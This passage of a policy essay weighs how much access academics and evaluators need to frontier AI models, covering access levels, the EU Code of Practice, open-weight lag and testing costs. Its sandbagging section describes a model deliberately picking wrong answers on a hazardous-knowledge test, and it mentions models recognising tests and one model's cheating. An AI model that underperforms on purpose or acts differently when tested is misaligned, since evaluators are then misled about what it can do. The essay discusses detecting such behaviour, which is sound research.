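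The saving depends on what the interface reports and on the kind of answer. It is largest for multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately. An interface that lists only the five most likely tokens may leave out one with a probability of 0.001. For a longer answer, the tester has to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, then add up the totals for every wording that counts, which is why BEAVER stopped at 32 tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The reported probability of "B" then applies only to that one chain of reasoning, so the tester must sample many chains and average their probabilities.

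### The least access for each question

The table lists the minimum access researchers need to give a useful answer to each type of question. It draws on the needs described by Bucknall and Trager and by Charnock and colleagues, though some placements are a matter of judgement.

| Research question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model ordinarily behave? | Sampling from a fixed version of the deployed system | Prompts that nobody tried |
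| What are the upper limits of its ability? | Sampling without refusals or filters, in a good harness; fine-tuning for a closer estimate | Whether better elicitation would bring out more |
| What causes a behaviour? | Inspecting and modifying activations, with information about training | Whether the explanation holds for other prompts |
| What effect did the training data have? | Searching the data; for proof of cause, training comparable models on different data | Whether a result from smaller models carries over |
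| How did an ability develop during training? | Sampling from checkpoints | Why it appeared when it did |
| Are the safeguards adequate? | Testing the whole system, with the option to switch each safeguard off and see its decisions | Attacks that nobody thought of |

A low score may only reflect weak elicitation, so no test can directly establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Fine-tuning often raises the estimate, and many researchers think it does so by bringing out something the model had already learned. If customers can fine-tune a model, testers need to do so too, because a malicious customer could.

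Different questions about training data require very different amounts of access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a tool that would let researchers check whether a given piece of text is in the training data, with a limit on the number of queries. Such a tool could settle many disputes about contaminated benchmarks without the developer having to release the data, although it might miss paraphrases. Showing that certain data *caused* a behaviour is much harder, because it can require retraining the model without those data, which no interface to a finished model allows. Researchers outside the companies can run such experiments only on models small enough for them to train.

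A researcher can learn when an ability appeared by giving each checkpoint the same test. The developer only has to keep the old checkpoints and run them on request.

Governments have already had more access to safeguards than customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to several versions of their safeguards. They also shared details such as the scores their filters assigned, according to Charnock and colleagues. With those scores, a tester can see whether a filter missed a request by a wide margin or nearly caught it.

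None of Bucknall and Trager's five kinds of access includes records of real use. Reuel and colleagues knew of no developer that had made its users' conversations widely available to researchers, even as summary data with privacy protections. A university could have all of a model's weights and still not know what people ask it or how often it fails them.

### A low score on a hazardous-knowledge test

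Suppose a developer wants to show that its model has little knowledge of dangerous biology, using a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. Guessing would get about 250 right, and the model gets 260. The model may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to answer, or it may have the knowledge and be deliberately choosing wrong answers.

A researcher with a customer account can start by reading the answers. If the model declined 300 questions, it got 260 right out of the 700 it attempted, where guessing would give 175. The low total then reflects refusals, and the model clearly knows something. Guessers rarely score more than about 30 below 250, so a model that attempts every question and gets only 150 right is probably avoiding correct answers, unless many of the questions are likely to mislead a model with partial knowledge. A model that was skilled at hiding its ability would aim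 for 250, the score expected from guessing.

Now suppose the model attempted all 1,000 questions and still got only 260 right. Safety training can lead a model to give a vague or wrong answer instead of openly refusing, so the tester next tries a version without that training and with the filters off. If this version gets 700 right, the safeguards were lowering the original score. The tester can then turn only the filters back on to see how much of the difference they account for.

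If the score stays near 260, refusal becomes an unlikely explanation. The tester can then read the model's raw chain of thought. If the model works out that the answer is C, writes that it should appear ignorant, and answers A, the chain of thought shows that it answered wrongly on purpose. Confused reasoning is only weak evidence of inability, because what a model writes may not reflect its internal processing, as Heidari and colleagues found with test recognition. The developer can also disclose which topics it removed from the training data. If it removed this subject, ignorance becomes more plausible, provided the tester trusts the developer's account.

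Log-probabilities can reveal partial knowledge. If a model usually assigns 40% probability to a wrong option and 35% to the right one on four-option questions, a test that records only its top choice doesn't show how close it came. Over 1,000 such questions, a model with no knowledge should assign the right option about 25% on average.

Fine-tuning is probably the most informative step. The tester trains the model on a few hundred questions with correct answers, then tests it on questions about *different* facts. If the score jumps to 600, the training is unlikely to have taught it all those facts, so it must have known many of them already. The two sets of questions might overlap more than they seem to, so the tester can check by fine-tuning on harmless questions only, or by giving the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge. A jump would show that the first score understated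 what the model knows, but not whether the model had deliberately held back or had merely become less likely to answer such questions.

White-box access lets the tester look for the answers inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations, in this case which option is correct. If the probe identifies the correct option far more often than the model chooses it, the model contains the information but may not be able to use it. The tester can then change the relevant activations and see whether the model answers correctly. Testers can also train probes to detect signs of deliberate underperformance. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025) that found white-box access useful for detecting such underperformance in open models.

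Checkpoints would help show how the score changed during training. If an earlier version scored 600, later training either erased the knowledge or suppressed it, and fine-tuning can help to tell which. If nothing raises the score at any level of access, inability is the best explanation, but it is not certain, because someone may later find a better way to draw the knowledge out.

### Information, time and the EU's "appropriate" access

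Evaluators with deep access to a model can still do poor work if they lack information or time. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions. Information covers the training data, the deployed system's configuration, the developer's own test results and its safeguards, and a developer can disclose each in more or less detail. The least detailed disclosure of test results is a bare statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The most detailed is the full reports and transcripts, which would let an evaluator check such a statement.

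Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, sampling methods, log-probabilities, filter responses | Full view of activations and gradients, custom loss functions, direct testing of filters |
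| Information | Standing instructions, topics included in and excluded from training, performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, detailed test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time before release | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

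The terms in the last row come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can follow the Code or show compliance in another way. Those that follow it have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The glossary of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research and technology.

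Charnock and colleagues based the match between their levels and these terms mainly on what developers already do. They count AL1 as best practice because developers commonly allow black-box testing before release, and because other parts of the Code call for versions with the fewest safeguards and for chains of thought. They count AL2 as the state of the art because companies have offered most of its elements at some point. AL3 goes beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

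This reading may set the minimum too low. If best practice means whatever developers accept, they can keep the standard low by all offering little. But the Code also requires access to be suitable for its purpose, and AL1 would not be suitable when only fine-tuning could show whether a risk is real. Charnock and colleagues partly concede this, writing that best practice is not necessarily enough to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also lists activations and gradients among the Code's examples of adequate access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to both for AL3.

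Academic expertise can qualify someone as an outside evaluator, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The developer may do without outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. The duty to use them applies to systemic risk assessments, so it offers little to a university researcher who wants to study how a model learned grammar, for example.

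The Code is more definite about time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Sonnet 4 came out before the Code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models, were not due to start until 2 August 2026. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

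One drawback of longer testing is that the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 business days, so the evaluators end up testing a version that nobody will use. Repeating some of the tests on the final version would reduce this problem. Twenty business days is still short for many kinds of research. The laboratory sessions in the biology trial lasted twice as long, and a doctoral student who first has to invent a method would need far longer.

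### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they are likely to miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. They cannot study the model separately from its filters, and explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, testers can search for failures more efficiently and use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities.

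*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, the simpler kind, as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper says that this access works on any model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and guarantees results that match how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is too strong, because the guarantee fails if the developer changes the system after the audit or if the model recognises the test. But the paper does not settle when an audit needs more than the minimum, so the two positions are closer than the other paper's title suggests.

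Evidence since 2024 supports the claims Casper and colleagues made about hidden abilities and rare failures. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues, in which testers who could alter a model or its internal states found harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Angell and colleagues also had to alter their models to estimate rare failures efficiently. All of these results come from open models. Casper is also an author of the 2026 paper that surveys this evidence, so that paper is not a fully independent check on the 2024 one.

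Other recent testing failures were problems of validation. Harness settings held down Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, SWE-bench contained faulty tasks, and METR had difficulty deciding how to count cheating. These problems had little to do with a model's internals, so a tester with complete white-box access could run into all of them.

Part of the disagreement arises because the meaning of "black-box" has changed. Casper and colleagues objected that black-box testers cannot separate a model from its filters. Charnock and colleagues include the ability to switch the filters off in AL1, so testers at that level can make the separation. An evaluator with everything in AL1 is much better placed than the auditors Casper and colleagues described in 2024.

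Whether access to outputs is enough depends mostly on the claim being tested. One repeatable transcript can show that a model will do something harmful. To support the claim that it cannot, testers need to try the strongest methods available, which include fine-tuning and often examining or modifying the model's internals. Even these methods can only strengthen the evidence for that claim, not prove it.

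The case is stronger for AL2 than for AL3. Log-probabilities and fine-tuning have known uses on large models, and Charnock and colleagues judge that developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risk. The benefit of reading a frontier model's activations is less certain, and the researchers interviewed in 2023 disagreed about it. One hoped that interpretability would eventually show how truthful a model is without a million samples. Another compared the field to neuroscience, which they said had barely explained how the brain works after 30 years. A developer could help settle this by giving two outside teams the same closed model for the same length of time, one with AL2 and the other with AL3, and comparing what they find.

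## The case for academic access to frontier models, premise by premise

The argument that developers should give academics more access to frontier models than paying customers get has five premises:

1. Developers' own assessments of their models are not enough.
2. Some findings about weaker or open-weight models do not carry over to frontier models.
3. Outsiders with access find things that insiders miss or do not publish.
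4. Academics add something that contracted evaluators and state institutes do not.
5. Developers can give this access at acceptable risk.

Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others, and each rejection leads to a different policy. If developers' own assessments were enough, outside testing would be unnecessary. If findings about open-weight models always carried over to closed ones, universities could study only open-weight models. If academics added nothing of their own, developers could reserve deep access for evaluators such as METR and for state institutes. The premise about risk depends on security and trade secrets, and needs separate treatment.

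### Accurate scores, selectively published

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not relying on what a developer reports about its own model. The developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It may also miss a flaw, sometimes because it would rather not know about it.

Accurate scores can also mislead readers if the developer chose which ones to publish. A well-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

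In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model at once, then publish a score only for the one they released. The team used an automated crawler to collect about 5,800 of the leaderboard's contests between models from January to March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

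Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. For N identical copies,

> expected best score ≈ true score + c × (standard error of one score)

where c is about 1.5 for ten copies, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues tried this on the leaderboard itself with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the company Cohere. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and luck alone would put the best of 27 copies about 20 points above its true score.

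LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but the experiment was meant to show how far chance can move a model in the ranking. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fades to zero as new votes come in. The two estimates are compatible, since more votes mean a smaller standard error. The larger gains in the study's simulation deserve little weight. They are about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and LMArena objects that the result depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

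New votes remove luck but not real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena considers this a service because it helps companies find their best model. That depends on whether the model visitors like best is also better at other things. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and measured them on ArenaHard, an automated test whose results closely track the leaderboard. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but other tasks benefited little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't apply to the leaderboard itself.

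LMArena also says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, had complained that LMArena's first replies ignored the cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. He also recalled that Meta did not release the Llama 4 model that had topped the leaderboard. TechCrunch asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon for comment on the study, and none responded immediately. Google DeepMind disputed some of the numbers, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

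Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals. That is a reason to check their interpretation, but LMArena does not deny that companies tested many variants in private.

The case gives limited support to the premise that developers' assessments are not enough. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 could allow for luck, but the public did not have that number. The study doesn't show that developers select their safety results in the same way, though they have similar reasons to. Developers also publish inconvenient results, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The remedy Singh and colleagues put first, permanent publication of every score, would not require anyone to have deeper access to a model.

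### The objection from open-weight models

Outside researchers can already download capable models to study. They can read every activation in an open-weight model, fine-tune it, and keep a copy that nobody else can update or retire. Much of the recent evidence on hidden abilities, rare failures and internal signs that a model recognizes a test comes from such models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests closed models, but says that some of its research requires open weights.

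These models are also not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates.

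| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

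The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its own measure the gap has narrowed.

A lag this short is a serious problem for the argument for academic access. Academic work often takes longer, so open-weight models can nearly match a closed model by the time a study of it is published. Hong and colleagues, for example, published their biology trial six months after its last session. For a question that will still matter in a year, such as how models store facts, a researcher may do better to wait six months for a comparable open-weight model with full access than to study a closed model now through a customer account.

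But the number of months can make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also depends on how one counts. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar point with a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

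The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. When CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

### What only the closed model can settle

Studying an open-weight model of equal ability would still leave some questions about a closed model unanswered, including whether its safeguards work. According to AISI, measures such as monitoring, filters and banning users require control over access, so developers can't apply them to every copy of an open-weight model. Developers can still train the model to refuse requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model in AISI's tests, refused some hacking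 tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. A university can learn something about filters in general by building one around an open-weight model, but somebody has to test a particular closed model's own filters to find out whether they let dangerous requests through.

To explain a model's behaviour, a researcher also needs to know its training history, because two models can have the same score after very different training. Janus's explanation of a model's odd behaviour failed because it assumed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the developer had not used on that model. Open weights alone do not solve this problem, because many developers who release weights keep the training data private. For questions about training, a smaller model with published data may be more useful than a larger one with only its weights available.

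New abilities often appear first in closed models. AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. It warns that its estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Until they do, researchers can study these abilities only in closed models, and warnings may be most useful during that period. Some safety findings could also change as models improve. Li and colleagues found that the newest model in each closed family was the best at recognising when it was being tested, so a reassuring result from an older or weaker model may not hold for its successor.

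These examples are enough to support the premise, which claims only that *some* findings do not carry over, but they don't show how often this happens. A more direct test would be to run the same experiment on an open-weight model and a closed model of similar ability, with the closed model's developer providing the necessary access. If the results agreed across many kinds of question, the case for academic access would be much weaker and would mainly cover safeguards, training history and the newest abilities.

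### Sharing one copy of a large open model

Few university groups can run the largest open-weight models on their own machines. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 470 gigabytes, so a researcher needs six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it.

A shared facility can reduce this cost by keeping one copy of the model loaded for many groups. A researcher writes a short program that specifies the prompts, the layers to read and any activations to change. The facility runs the model with those instructions and sends back only the requested values, so the researcher never has to download the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project led from Northeastern University, works this way. Another team can repeat the experiment on the same weights. Full fine-tuning is harder to share because every project needs its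 own altered copy.

Such facilities strengthen the objection from open-weight models because they make full access practical for groups without large budgets. They could also be a template for "de facto white-box" access to closed systems, where the developer would run the same kind of service on its own servers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a third party, such as the US National AI Research Resource, could manage a research interface to frontier models. A closed model would still need stricter controls than an open one, because its developer would have to stop users from reconstructing the weights from the values they receive.

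### What outsiders found with ordinary access

A study from the summer of 2026 is a good example of what outsiders can learn about frontier models without deep access. In most tests of whether AI agents can do AI research, a program scores the result, so the tests cover only tasks with a fixed measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test open-ended research. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One was about the "personas" of language models, and the other about detecting when models that analyse tables become unreliable. The test had three steps:

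1. The original authors wrote down their research question without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power and the open web to answer the question and write a paper.
3. The original authors graded the paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The original papers were not public, so the agent could not have learned their findings in training or found them online.

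The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed the team's help with only one software bug. Their research judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable hypotheses but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, failed in similar ways, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

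This is early evidence, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only two papers. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had spent months on their own answers to the same question. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and survey responses, but could publish the full agent logs for only one of the two papers because the other paper was still private. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result could soon be out of date.

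Still, the study adds to what developers had published. Anthropic had cited its model's rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions, judged by another language model, as evidence of progress towards self-improving AI. OpenAI had said at a product launch that Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this contribution is missing from OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety. Both claims could be true even if the agents have the weaknesses that the graders found. Staff at the two companies may already know about those weaknesses from daily use, so the study is better evidence that outsiders publish weaknesses the companies do not than that they discover new ones.

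The team needed very little special access, since it used the models through ordinary interfaces and OpenAI donated credits for the run with Sol. The hardest things to obtain were probably the two unpublished papers and several days of their authors' time. Universities produce such papers constantly. Developers have unpublished research too, but their staff would be grading their employer's product.

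Ordinary access was not enough to test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The team was still trying to get suitable access when it published. The study also gives a small example of findings from weaker models that do not carry over to stronger ones. In a pilot run, the older GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the team's agent software effectively, but Opus 4.8 could. A team limited to the older model might have concluded that agents cannot even do the engineering. The failures of judgement, however, appeared in models from two companies.

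Other outsiders have made discoveries without deep access. Singh and colleagues used a crawler, public records and Cohere's own data. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar per audit to find altered models at commercial providers, and a LessWrong contributor found faults in SWE-bench Pro by reading its tasks. These cases support the claim that outsiders find things, but they also suggest that much useful work doesn't require special permission.

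Specialised evaluators have made the clearest gains from deeper access to closed models. METR, for example, read Sol's raw chain of thought when it investigated the model's cheating. There is less evidence on what academics would find with the same access, partly because few have had it. Lack of access can also stop a project before it starts, as Bucknall and Trager heard in their interviews. Such projects leave no published findings, so a count of published discoveries probably understates the value of access, though the missing discoveries may not be important. A trial that gave a few university teams deeper access and compared their results with those of teams using customer accounts would be more informative than guessing.

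### What academics add

Much of the argument for outside scrutiny is not specific to academics. Anderljung and colleagues list government agencies, academics, non-profits and private companies as possible scrutineers. But they say good scrutineers resemble scientists more than auditors, because they have to look for problems that nobody has defined yet. A fixed test is easier to game, as when Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.

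Academics are better placed to work this way mainly because they can choose their questions. A contracted evaluator usually has to answer the question in its contract before a release date, and a state institute has to prioritize risks that concern its government. Neither has much reason to spend a year checking whether hundreds of benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, as Bean and colleagues did. Academics can also study questions with no obvious link to danger, such as how a model learns grammar, and some of those may later matter for safety.

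Academics can also publish more freely. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models in 2025 but did not publish an analysis until 2026. It may have had good reasons to wait, but other researchers could not use or check the numbers in the meantime. But deep access could reduce this advantage. If a university team has to sign the same confidentiality agreement as a contracted evaluator, it may be no freer to publish. The argument for academics therefore depends on the terms of access as well as the amount.

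Universities also develop methods and train people. Evaluators with only a few weeks before a release depend on existing methods, and a doctoral student can spend years developing one. Anderljung and colleagues recommend public funding for training more people outside the companies to evaluate models. If only employees of a few developers could practise on frontier models, independent evaluators and state institutes would have to recruit from the companies they are supposed to check.

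Critics usually complain that academics are slow, but peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Academics can work faster when they publish before peer review. For example, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators about what agents could do as of June 2026 and released the results on 10 August. But readers then have to judge the work without even that imperfect check, so it is more important that the authors release their data.

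Small budgets limit what academics can do with access. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, mainly because each one took experts days to review. Academics also get less data about how people use models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic received 62.8% of the data from Chatbot Arena, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined.

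Academics are not always independent of the industry either. OpenAI funded part of the Kirgis study with credits, and Cohere employees led the leaderboard study. Chatbot Arena started as an academic project, and Singh and colleagues suggest that its problems may have built up through a series of concessions to large companies. Still, a university researcher may be freer to refuse a company's terms than an evaluator whose income depends on the next contract.

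The distinction between academics and other researchers is also less clear than the premise suggests. The leaderboard study combined Cohere staff with researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. The Kirgis study had co-authors at AISI, and one of its two unpublished papers came from a team there. In both cases, the industry or government members brought something the academics lacked, such as Cohere's ability to submit its own models to the leaderboard. Developers could offer access to mixed teams like these, while the academic members keep the right to choose the question and publish the answer.

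The premise that academics add something distinct holds best for research that nobody would commission and that takes longer than a release schedule allows. A contracted evaluator or a state institute will often be the better choice for an urgent check on whether a new model can help with a cyberattack, because it has a team and tests ready. Most academics need a version that stays unchanged for a year or two more than they need three weeks with an unreleased model. They also need access to output probabilities and fine-tuning, and enough information about the model's training to interpret their results.

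## Money, interrupted service and legal risk

Researchers can do much of the useful work on closed models with a customer account. But they pay for every answer, can lose the service at short notice, and have accepted terms that may forbid their research.

### The price of a sound test

Developers charge by the token, usually at a low rate for text the model reads and a higher rate for text it writes. The price of a test is therefore

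> trials × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

As the section on verification showed, 3,000 independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Suppose the developer charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which was Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.5 when it launched in November 2025. With plausible lengths for three kinds of task, the bill varies more than a thousandfold:

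| Kind of trial | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price of 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 200 | $22.50 |
| Answer after long reasoning | 500 | 10,000 | $757.50 |
| Agent task with many steps | 2 million | 100,000 | $37,500 |

The agent reads so much because it rereads the record of all earlier steps at each new step. Discounts for repeated text can cut the cost of this rereading considerably.

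To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new instruction raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, a researcher needs roughly 1,600 attempts with the old instruction and 1,600 with the new one, which cost about $40,000 in total. Testing each additional model costs the same again. These figures exclude pilot runs and the cost of using a second model to judge the answers.

Most university groups cannot afford to run the longest tasks often enough for sound statistics. Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agent $3,000 of model use for one research project. Thirty such attempts would cost $90,000, and even if none failed, they would only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. Organisations with larger budgets also have small samples. ARC Prize spent about $360,000 on twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI used more than $220,000 of compute to test models on problems left by the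 mathematician Paul Erdős.

Costs this high are new. Around 2022, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane) estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had cost $24. The study probably used about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of 20 tokens each, at OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens. The paper also calculated that $9.5 million, about the cost of training one large model at the time, would have given every doctoral student in AI in the United States $500 for such work. At the prices in the table, $500 would not pay for one test of 3,000 reasoned answers, although each token costs less than half as much as it did then.

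In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that benchmarks were getting more expensive to run on the newest models, while the price of reaching any fixed level of performance was falling quickly. Researchers who can wait a year will pay much less to study an ability that is new today, but those who want to study the newest models have to pay the higher price, which favours companies and well-funded institutes. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a report based partly on interviews with researchers, Harrington and Vermeulen described the cost as an inequitable barrier and made subsidised access their first recommendation.

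### Public computers and donated credits

Governments have mostly responded to the cost of AI research by paying for computers. The UK's AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories give researchers time on public supercomputers. This helps research on open-weight models but not on Claude or GPT-6, because their developers will not put the weights on somebody else's computer.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that began as a pilot in 2024, comes closer to including closed models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI developers have contributed credits for their services through NAIRR. These credits cover the cost of using the services, but they give researchers only the access that any customer can buy, which doesn't include a model's activations or a version without filters.

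*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* had recommended a more ambitious plan, in which the NAIRR would run one interface to many large models, hosting some itself and passing requests for others to their developers. Researchers could spend their public computing budgets on either kind, and the interface would support fine-tuning and interpretability research. The paper said private companies would probably be the hardest to recruit, and suggested paying them or offering strong security to protect their intellectual property. Both ideas still seem sensible, but a public body that pays list prices for agent tests would use up its budget quickly.

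### Free use for 100,000 scientists

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger gift, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. According to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists*, it gives selected faculty and postdoctoral scientists free use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then OpenAI's best publicly available model. The first 10,000 were to start that summer, at institutions such as the Institute for Advanced Study, and the number is to reach 100,000 through 2027. Each researcher gets roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription, with higher usage limits, and can invite four collaborators. OpenAI does not train on their data by default.

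The programme should help researchers who use a model to study other subjects. A geneticist can get help with code and literature, and the package includes more than 75 tools for fields such as genomics and drug discovery. At list price, a year's access for 100,000 people would cost $240 million, though OpenAI will spend less than that to provide it.

The programme offers much less to people who study the model itself. ChatGPT is designed for someone typing questions, whereas a test of 3,000 prompts needs a programming interface, which OpenAI bills separately. A subscription also does not let researchers control the standing instructions or filters, see output probabilities or access the weights. For example, a psychologist could use the programme to explore how Sol Pro talks about grief and perhaps find something worth testing, but would have to pay to test it.

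Critics quoted by IBTimes UK call OpenAI's offer of 100,000 free accounts a way to make scientists dependent on one company before its rivals can reach them. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but it isn't a reason for a scientist to refuse a useful tool. A more important concern for academic access is that governments and companies could count every account as an outside researcher with access to a frontier model, when few of those researchers could check any claim OpenAI makes about it.

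### What Anthropic restricted in June 2026

A developer can also block paying customers from using a model to work on their subject. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development.

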